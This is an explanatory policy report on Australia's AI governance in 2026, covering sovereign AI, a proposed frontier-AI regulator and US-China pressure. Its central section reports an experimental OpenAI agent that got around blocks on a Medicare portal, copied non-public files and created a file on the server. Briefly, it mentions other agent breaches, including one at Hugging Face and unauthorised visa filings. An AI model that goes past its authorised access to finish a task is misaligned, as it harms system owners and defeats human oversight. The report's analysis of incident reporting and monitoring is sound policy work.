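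By the middle of 2026, Wong was giving AI more weight and treating it as a strategic force. In her Manila speech in July, four months before the Senate address, she described AI as "reshaping the foundations of our societies and the nature of conflict". AAP's *Minister vows 'single power' won't set country's future* quoted the speech in advance. In August she gave another major speech, the *2026 Allan Gyngell Lecture* at the Lowy Institute.

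### Sovereign AI and the parliamentary committee

Albanese had also promised that Australia would be more than "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas". The usual term for this ambition is sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run and control AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In Australia, people use the term in two rather different senses.

Albanese said that foreign companies developing AI in Australia would add to the country's sovereign capability. The government was also building a secure AI platform for its own agencies and considering what part Australian-made models should play. In *AI in Australia's interests: Answering the call*, Kim and Brown (2026) saw his speech as a turning point and warned that reliance on overseas providers left the country exposed.

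In October 2026, local technology firms told a Senate committee that the government should build domestic AI capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training models in Australia. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that they wanted the government to buy from local suppliers even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

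The firms stood to gain from such a policy, but they had identified a real weakness. An American company whose model runs in a data centre outside Melbourne still controls the model and can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. The firms' remedy could also conflict with Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which limits how far Australia can favour its own suppliers. Breaking trade rules would be awkward for a foreign minister who defends them against China.

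The opposition MP Andrew Hastie made a third complaint in his address *Speech Intersekt Melbourne 2026*, where he described AI as a race between the United States and China in which Australia "isn't even on the starting blocks" (Hastie 2026).

Parliament also had a joint committee on AI, with members from both houses. Such committees can hold inquiries, question witnesses in public and make recommendations, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change a product. This one heard from American AI executives, including Jason Kwon of OpenAI, and from Australian researchers. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was disappointing the members had not asked Kwon harder questions.

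When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied those questions himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). The demand was also something of an admission, because members of parliament rarely know enough about frontier AI to cross-examine the people who build it and, without a regulator, no official body had the job of doing so for them.

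### The law in August 2026

In August 2026, AI companies had to obey consumer, privacy and copyright law, and the government had ruled out a copyright exception that would have let them train on Australian work without permission. The 2024 offence on sexual deepfakes and enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act dealt with AI more directly. Ministers were also working on a digital duty of care, which would make companies design their products to prevent harm, but they had not yet legislated it.

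No Australian law applied specifically to the developers of frontier AI. A company could release a new model in Australia without testing it for dangerous capabilities or letting an independent evaluator examine it. If one of its agents got out of control, no AI law required the company to tell the government. The bill Albanese had promised for 2027 was mainly about data centres and copyright. Ministers did not announce the planned AI regulator until November.

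## The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal and the planned AI regulator, June to November 2026

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach led to the planned AI regulator, but in August ministers did not yet know about it. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September.

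### What the agent did

According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI had given the agent the ordinary research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal training and evaluation and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

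The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up Medicare spending figures, and got around the blocks on its non-public parts. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent took both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent therefore changed a government computer as well as reading from it, although nobody has reported any damage.

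The OpenAI agent also accessed three other government systems in June, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. Albanese also said that no personal details appeared to have been taken, and in November he called the direct consequences "minor". *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the information from the portal has since become public anyway. Australians have to rely on the company responsible and the government for assurance about personal data, and the government has not published its own report.

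The agent was trying to finish its assignment and went past limits that a human researcher would have recognised. The technical term for this is misaligned behaviour, which means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Ministers called the agent "rogue", but no public evidence suggests that it had a plan of its own.

### Who knew, and when

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an order of events based on them. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in California when it happened.

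| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and alert the government's cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
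| 24 September | With the breach now public, the government sets the terms of a rapid review |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 10 November | The government releases 18 recommendations and announces a regulator |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and noticed only when it reviewed what it called "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. It then waited another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed its warning to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", much as a member of the public might have reported a flaw in the website. *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

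The government was slow too. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to find the email, and a weekend passed before its staff began checking whether the weakness was real. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

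Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026), and he complained to Sam Altman, its chief executive. OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again to the parliamentary committee on AI.

### The case for prosecuting OpenAI

OpenAI broke no clear duty by staying silent. Australian law requires some organisations to report cyber incidents, but the duty generally falls on the victim. The operator of a power grid or a major hospital must report a serious attack within 12 hours of learning of it, and an organisation that loses personal information must tell the people affected if serious harm is likely. OpenAI owned the software that broke in, which as far as anyone knows took no personal information.

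The criminal law is not much better suited to the case. The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted computer data, punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. But software is not a person and cannot be charged, and the people who started the run apparently wanted only figures on skin medicines. OpenAI's location would have been less of an obstacle, because the offence covers access from overseas to a computer in Australia.

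Several Australian AI experts nevertheless called for a prosecution, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A person who got around the blocks on a government server and copied non-public files could expect the police to investigate. If a company can avoid that by leaving the work to an agent, it has less reason to control its agents. OpenAI had also chosen to give live internet access to a model without its usual safeguards.

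The one plausible route for prosecutors would have been a Criminal Code rule that lets a court treat a company as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated that kind of offence. They would have had to show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by its agents, not merely that it was careless. That would be hard to show of a company that discovers a breach from its own records and reports it, even late.

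The government has not fully explained why OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional, and Albanese stressed how little harm it had done. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, came closer when he said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His remark implies that the government thinks such an argument might work now.

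### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. The other participants were Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the review to decide whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and ways of sharing information were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The terms covered what AI companies should have to tell the government and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter them.

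The review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. They serve several purposes:

- On reporting, the government should consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time. It should also explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.
- On the criminal law, the Attorney-General's Department should look at penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and at a new offence of failing to prevent harm.
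- On the government's own computers, agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen their basic cyber defences and leave fewer systems reachable from the internet.
- On expertise, the AI Safety Institute should work out what capacity it needs for research and testing, and the government should encourage frontier AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia.
- On emergencies, the agencies responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect each hazard and report by the end of 2026.

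Accepting these recommendations committed the government to less than it seems, because so many of them are only to consider or explore a measure. The one on mandatory reporting has no start date and creates no duty by itself. The practical work on government computers has the best chance of preventing a repeat, because agencies can do it without a new law, and it would also help against human hackers. Some of this work had already begun. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that in late September the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems.

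The recommendations on reporting and on criminal law could also conflict. A company that must report a break-in by its agent may be giving police the evidence for a prosecution, so its lawyers will want to say as little as possible. The review suggested protections like the existing "limited use" rules, which largely stop regulators from using against a company what it tells the government's cyber agencies about an incident. Such protections should lead to more reports, but if they are too broad they could shield the companies that most deserve punishment. Parliament could protect the report itself and leave investigators free to gather the same facts in other ways.

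### Failure to prevent

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence is the review's answer to the problem of intent. As the recommendation describes it, a company would commit the offence if:

- it was responsible for developing an AI model;
- the model engaged in harmful conduct;
- the company failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew about it. Australia's foreign bribery law already works this way. Since 2024, a company has committed an offence if an employee or contractor bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. As worded, the AI proposal is more favourable to companies, because the lack of reasonable steps is part of the offence and prosecutors would normally have to prove it. That would be hard when the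 evidence is in the records of a company in San Francisco, so the Attorney-General's Department may prefer to put the burden on the company, as the bribery law does.

The recommendation leaves open what "reasonable steps" would mean. Workplace safety law offers a model, because employers must already do what is reasonably practicable to protect people. Courts consider how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, what the employer knew or should have known, what precautions were available and what they cost. For an AI developer, the precautions might include:

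- testing whether a model tries to get around access controls before letting it use the internet;
- running experimental agents on a closed network with copies of websites;
- watching agents as they work, with a way to stop them.

If the offence had been in force in June, the first element would have been easy to prove, because OpenAI had developed the model. The second element, harm, is doubtful. If harm means injury, loss or exposed personal data, there may have been none, and the portal's contents are now public. A prosecution would probably depend on parliament treating unauthorised access as harmful in itself, as the existing computer offence in effect does.

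The prosecution would have had considerable evidence on the third element. The model lacked the usual safeguards and had access to real websites, and OpenAI took weeks to discover the breach. The company could reply that it was running agents on an enormous scale, that no agent had done this to an Australian agency before, and that its own review eventually found the breach. The decision to leave this model on the open internet would look much worse if OpenAI's staff already knew from earlier tests that similar models had broken into systems.

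The laws Albanese proposed will not affect OpenAI's liability for the June incident unless parliament takes the rare step of making a criminal law retrospective. He avoided saying whether the incident would have breached them.

The offence is also narrower than some critics want. Toby Walsh, the Sydney AI professor, argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But the proposed offence would apply to the company, which cannot go to prison. Executives would be liable only if parliament included them in the law, perhaps through the separate penalties for egregious non-compliance. The proposal also does not settle what happens when the developer may have made the harm possible but someone else chose it, as when a customer tells an agent to attack someone or another firm removes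 a model's safeguards.

### The announcement of 10 November

Albanese released the recommendations on 10 November and went further than the review had. Its authors had asked the government to consider mandatory reporting. He said there would be mandatory duties and a regulator to enforce them, and Wong was able to cite the plan to the Senate two weeks later. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
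- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- let independent evaluators examine their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a company explains which dangers it looks for and how it will respond to them;
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first duty is the most relevant to the June breach. OpenAI had not released the model, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. The ten guardrails that the government dropped in 2025 focused mainly on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Since then, the companies' internal models have become a danger to outsiders even before release. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the announcement followed a string of hacking incidents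 involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke its safety and security duties, refused an independent check or failed to report an incident quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checking, according to officials. The institute would then no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. Because it would be separate from the regulator that issues the fines, a company's engineers might also talk to it more freely.

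Much remains undecided, beginning with which companies the law would cover. The duties would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) says the government defines these as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. That definition is too vague for a company to tell whether it is covered. The European Union and California both use the amount of computing power that went into training a model, which is crude but easy to measure. If the law covered only the most advanced models, older models would also fall outside it as newer ones overtook them, even if the older ones could still break into a government website.

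Ministers have not set the size of the penalties or defined "rapidly". The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of learning of the breach, the government would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. A reporting duty therefore also needs a duty to monitor agents, which the government could include under security controls.

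Enforcing the rules against foreign companies may be the hardest problem. Courts do not generally collect another country's fines, so the regulator would need leverage over the company in Australia, such as a local office, government contracts or the right to sell there. OpenAI has customers in Australia, so it has good reason to comply. A developer that sells nothing in Australia could still release an agent that accesses an Australian server, and a rule about companies that want to operate in the country would not cover it. The failure-to-prevent offence might, but someone would still have to bring the company to court.

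In July, Albanese promised an AI bill for early 2027, and the government plans to put the duties in it. The government has not set a date for introducing the bill and will need votes from outside Labor to pass it in the Senate. Until then, companies' cooperation remains voluntary.

### Reporting in Europe and California

Other governments already have reporting rules, and their experience suggests that the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cyber security breach. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

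California's narrow definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and events that raise the risk of a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' damage. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the case to show the gaps in such laws. The Medicare breach did less apparent harm than California's definition requires, so a new Australian law that copied the definition would probably not cover the breach that prompted it.

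OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI pointed out that European rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. The Australian plan does not yet require one either. It provides for independent evaluations of models, but laboratory tests of a model may not explain why an agent broke into a particular website in June.

The United States has also been moving towards disclosure at the federal level. In October Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). However, the detailed practices that federal agencies published a few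 days later were voluntary. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. A broad Australian duty that covered near misses would go further than California's law.

### Secrecy, testers and state power

The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, and a report on weak points in government networks could help an attacker. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, said the report showed that Australia had very good cyber defences and that people should feel "an enormous sense of confidence". Outsiders cannot check his claim, which is hard to reconcile with recommendations for stronger basic defences and fewer exposed systems. Services Australia also helped conduct the review, although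 its own inbox was involved in the events. The government could release a version without the technical details, as agencies often do after an accident.

Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes *Information Age*, asked where the plan provided for skilled people to do the testing and how anyone would know they were capable. The society has an interest, since its members might get the jobs, but the concern is sound. The AI Safety Institute would have to examine models from companies that can pay a single researcher a noticeable fraction of its starting budget. The government's reply so far is the recommendation that the institute consider what capacity it needs. Agreements to test models jointly with Britain and other countries would reduce the institute's workload, but an Australian regulator that relied on a foreign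 laboratory's findings might struggle to defend a fine in court.

The plan could also give the state too much power. Officials would gain access to unreleased models and to reports of weaknesses that those models had found. The Australian Signals Directorate both defends government networks and hacks foreign ones, and the same information would be useful for both jobs. The duty to adapt to new standards could let officials tighten the rules without asking parliament each time. The government says that the regulator will be "targeted", as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported, and that clear rules will build trust and attract investment. Limiting the law to a handful of very large companies protects ordinary businesses, but the bill will need separate rules to limit what agencies may do with the information they collect.

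## American and Chinese pressure on Australia's AI choices, September to November 2026

The companies that the planned regulator would supervise are nearly all American, and most of the strong alternatives to their products are Chinese. On 14 September 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said he opposed leaving AI rules to the companies or "to the superpowers", according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). Over the next ten weeks the United States brought Australia into two new AI agreements, then threatened to tax the kind of data centre Australia hoped to attract. China drafted export controls on its own AI.

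### The White House accord

At the White House on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

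The companies promised to keep strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of making the promises law later. The companies also agreed to guard against their models getting into other people's systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

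The promise about other people's systems was timely, because Australians had learned of the Medicare portal breach only days before. But the auditors are to report to each company's board, so a foreign government would still depend on the company to pass on a warning. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, had said two weeks earlier that Australia had no early warning system for AI threats and that its agencies needed to work with AI companies to spot them.

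The accord could help or hurt the Australian plan. A company that has accepted outside auditors in Washington will find it harder to tell Canberra that independent evaluation is unworkable. But American officials could argue that companies which already police themselves do not need a foreign regulator. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry Australian news have already angered the Trump administration, according to *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Washington also condemned as "censorship" Australia's plan to make platforms responsible for users' safety. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted in the story, thought ministers either did not expect an American backlash over AI or had decided that voters' worries mattered more.

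Vikas Kumar drew a more cautious lesson in the Lowy Institute's *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*. He argued that the United States can debate how fast to develop the technology because many of the leading companies are American, while Australia has to be ready for whatever they produce. He warned that rigid rules written for one generation of AI may suit the next badly. That is a good reason not to write particular testing methods into law, but a weaker objection to a duty to report break-ins, which would be equally useful for next year's models.

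### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and large computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for companies that want to release more technology openly. The newsletter ChinaTalk added that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

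The draft would change little for most Australian users. A Brisbane software firm that has downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it, as could a student with a Chinese chatbot on her phone. A Chinese cloud company would have to ask Beijing before running its best unreleased model in a Sydney data centre, but few Australian organisations rely on such an arrangement.

The longer-term risk is that China could share fewer of its AI models. Its companies have given away many of their best ones, but a licensing system would let officials slow or stop future releases without announcing a ban. Beijing did something similar with rare earths in 2025, when it began requiring export licences for several of the metals and slow approvals left some foreign car plants short of magnets. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls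 is to prevent misuse. Australian exporters who experienced the trade restrictions of 2020 have reason to watch whether officials use the power as the ministry describes.

### Chinese models in the region and in Canberra

Chinese companies give away "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, although they are some months behind the strongest American products. They are cheap to use and easy to adapt to local languages, and a government can run one without sending its data abroad.

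Those advantages have attracted users even among America's partners. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on American models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in their share of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, by about 17 per cent to 16. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one engineer may download a model many times, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers.

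Australia's main restriction on Chinese AI is a ban from February 2025 on the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, announced that federal departments had to remove DeepSeek's apps and services from government systems and devices because of the risk to national security. The ban did not apply to private citizens or businesses, and it did not cover other Chinese AI companies. The government had banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from its devices in 2023, and an earlier government had excluded the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE from the 5G mobile network in 2018.

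The ban is easiest to justify for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China, where the authorities can demand access. A downloaded model running on an Australian computer does not have that problem, but it may still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan or have security flaws. In 2025 a testing body in the US Commerce Department reported that agents built on the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested were on average twelve times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. The department has an interest in promoting American AI, and newer models have since replaced those in the test. An Australian AI Safety Institute with enough staff could run such tests, and the government could use the results to judge each Chinese model.

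### The Quad's 85 million dollars

The US government wants its partners in Asia to use American AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that "American-led systems" had to become the global default. He accused America's opponents of using other countries' dependence on them "as a leash".

On 31 October the foreign ministers of the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, met in Atlanta. They outlined plans for more than US$85 million in assistance to expand access to "trusted" AI across the Indo-Pacific, as Jha reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* (2026). Here "trusted" largely means not Chinese. The four countries' leaders endorsed one part of the plans, the Quad SI Accelerator, in Manila on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Quad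 Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026).

The pledge gave Australia a part in supplying AI to its neighbours, which suits a government that puts Southeast Asia and the Pacific at the centre of its diplomacy. But the pledge was small. At about 128 million Australian dollars, it would cover less than 2 per cent of the cost of the 7-billion-dollar data centre that OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC have planned for Sydney. The money could pay for training, subscriptions and pilot projects in several countries, but it would not be enough for any of them to build a frontier model. Brookings, another American think tank, noted that governments ranked help with building capacity first in the consultations for this year's United Nations dialogue on AI governance, yet the United States took part only at the working level. The Quad money only partly fills the gap in American diplomacy that Brookings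 described.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Australia signed a broader American-led agreement on 15 November as part of Pax Silica. The State Department launched this initiative in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia was one of the initiative's first seven signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By June 2026 the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean noted complaints that the initiative was non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but thought it better placed than its rivals.

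Ten members signed the November agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Besides Australia and the United States, they were Britain, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, Israel and two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect two things. The first is sensitive technology, including the materials and technical knowledge that go into AI supply chains. The second is critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) listed five proposed working groups, on:

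- "pro-innovation" policy;
- the use of advanced AI in important industries;
- cooperation along the AI supply chain;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI.

Signing did not oblige Australia to change any law. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration is political cooperation, with no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties, and any practical steps depend on later decisions. Much of it also matches what Australia already wanted. The country mines minerals that chipmakers need and would like buyers other than China. In 2025 Albanese promised to return the port of Darwin to Australian hands from the Chinese company that holds it on a 99-year lease.

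The working group on policy could be more awkward for Australia, which signed five days after Albanese had announced mandatory duties and significant penalties for frontier AI companies. An earlier Pax Silica declaration, which about 35 countries signed in June, shows the kind of policy Washington tends to favour. Its signatories committed to putting growth ahead of strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). American officials will be able to raise the Australian bill in the working group while ministers are still drafting it. Australia can reply there that public trust helps innovation, as its ministers have argued since 2024.

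### A tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November, five days after the signing in San Francisco, Trump told reporters at the White House that American companies could build data centres abroad only if they paid "a tremendous tax". He said China would otherwise "take all of them", and that his administration would not allow a planned centre in Finland to go ahead. He also said he had not yet told his officials, as Mollman reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who had attended the Quad meeting in Atlanta three weeks earlier, was standing with him.

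Trump gave no rate, date or legal basis for the tax. A new federal tax ordinarily needs an act of Congress, and the Republicans had just done very badly in the midterm elections. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) reported that voters' hostility to data centres was one of the issues, so it is unclear how many Americans want the extra centres that Trump hopes to keep in the United States. *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (Inquisitr, 2026) noted that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run centres abroad. These companies would presumably lobby against the plan.

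Even so, the threat should worry Australia. Finland belongs to Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), yet Trump still singled it out. The tax would also conflict with Australian agencies' requests. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that in September the government's cyber chief was urging Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia. The review of the Medicare breach made a similar recommendation.

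The threat weakens Albanese's bargaining position too. In July he argued that Australia could set terms because AI companies need land and energy. A company facing a heavy American tax has less reason to accept Australian conditions on power, water and copyright, since it could avoid both the tax and the conditions by building at home. Australia would then lose the construction work and computing capacity.

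### What the data centres are worth, and to whom

Economists quoted by Reuters estimate that Australia's data centre build-out will be worth 150 billion dollars by 2030. Australia would keep only part of that spending, because much of the cost of an AI data centre is imported chips and servers. Construction employs many people for a few years, but the finished building needs far fewer. The more lasting gains are tax, rent, new power supply if the government enforces its conditions, and computers that Australian researchers and agencies can use without sending data overseas.

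American AI companies and local partners are planning two of the largest projects. OpenAI and NextDC plan a 612-megawatt centre in Sydney, which still needs approval from the New South Wales authorities. Anthropic and its partner plan a 2,160-megawatt centre in Queensland, which at full load would draw roughly a tenth of the average demand on eastern Australia's grid. The Queensland project needs approval from the state government and from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the treasurer on whether foreign investments are in the national interest.

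Australia's data centre industry has both Australian and foreign owners. NextDC is listed on the Australian stock exchange. AirTrunk, which began in Sydney, has belonged since 2024 to a group led by the American investment firm Blackstone. Amazon owns and runs data centres for its cloud business and has promised to spend 20 billion dollars in Australia between 2025 and 2029. The Australian government's Future Fund owns part of CDC, which stores a great deal of government data.

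These differences would matter if Trump's tax became law. If the tax fell on companies that build data centres, an American firm could avoid it by renting space from NextDC. If it fell on the use of American chips or on spending abroad, it would also apply to the Sydney project.

Australia has few alternatives to the United States and China for AI computing. Only 12 per cent of the world's capacity is outside those two countries, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, which took the figure from a US Federal Reserve note of October 2025. Earlier in 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity and China 15 per cent, but its survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Such counts usually go by where the computers are, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt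 or Sydney adds to the 12 per cent. The share that other countries control is therefore smaller.

Australia has several imperfect options. It can rent American models that run overseas, which is the cheapest option but gives it the least control. It can host American companies and attach conditions, as Albanese proposes. It can run Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, with careful testing. It can also pay for public computing, but it would still have to buy the chips from a company like Nvidia, and the US government decides which countries may have the best ones. Every option leaves Australia dependent on a great power, so in practice it must decide how to spread that dependence and what terms to set. The title of the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* describes this approach well.

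### Data centres as a security risk

Two days before the address, the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani reported that Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, had warned that data centres whose real owners or funding were unclear could expose sensitive information (Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*).

A hostile owner's staff might copy data that customers had not properly encrypted, or record which organisations were communicating and when. The owner could also threaten to cut off a customer that had no quick alternative. A foreign service could rent servers in Australia to run an influence operation, so that its traffic appeared to come from inside the country. Ownership checks would not catch this, because the service would not need to own the building.

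In 2016 Chinese investors bought almost half of the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data centre held Defence Department files. The department decided to move the files out by 2020, but the move took longer than planned. No one has shown that the investors tried to read the files. The case was still a warning to Australia that a safe owner can sell to a riskier one after a customer has moved in, and that moving out can be slow.

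The government can block a foreign purchase on security grounds, and the law on critical infrastructure requires many data centres to report who owns and controls them. These powers work best when the buyer is known. Burgess was concerned about money that passes through several companies or arrives as a loan, where the investor named on the form may not be the one in control. A rush to approve $150 billion of construction would make such money harder to trace.

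American courts can order American companies such as OpenAI and Amazon to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. An Australian agency has to consider this when choosing where to keep its records, although the companies do not hide who they are and an open demand under American law is not foreign interference in the Australian sense.

### The Philippine refusal and the ASEAN-Japan statement

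The question of whose law applies in a data centre came up more directly in the Philippines. The United States wants to build a Pax Silica technology hub there, about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people protested against it, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). In May the *Philippine Star* reported that Manila had rejected an American request for diplomatic immunity for the hub.

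In mid-November, when Trump came to Manila for a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s government declined for now to sign a deal for data centres that would operate under American law. The Philippines stayed in Pax Silica and kept its defence treaty with the United States. Marcos showed that an ally could accept the general principles and refuse a particular contract. But his government may still sign a revised version, and the protests gave him a domestic reason to wait.

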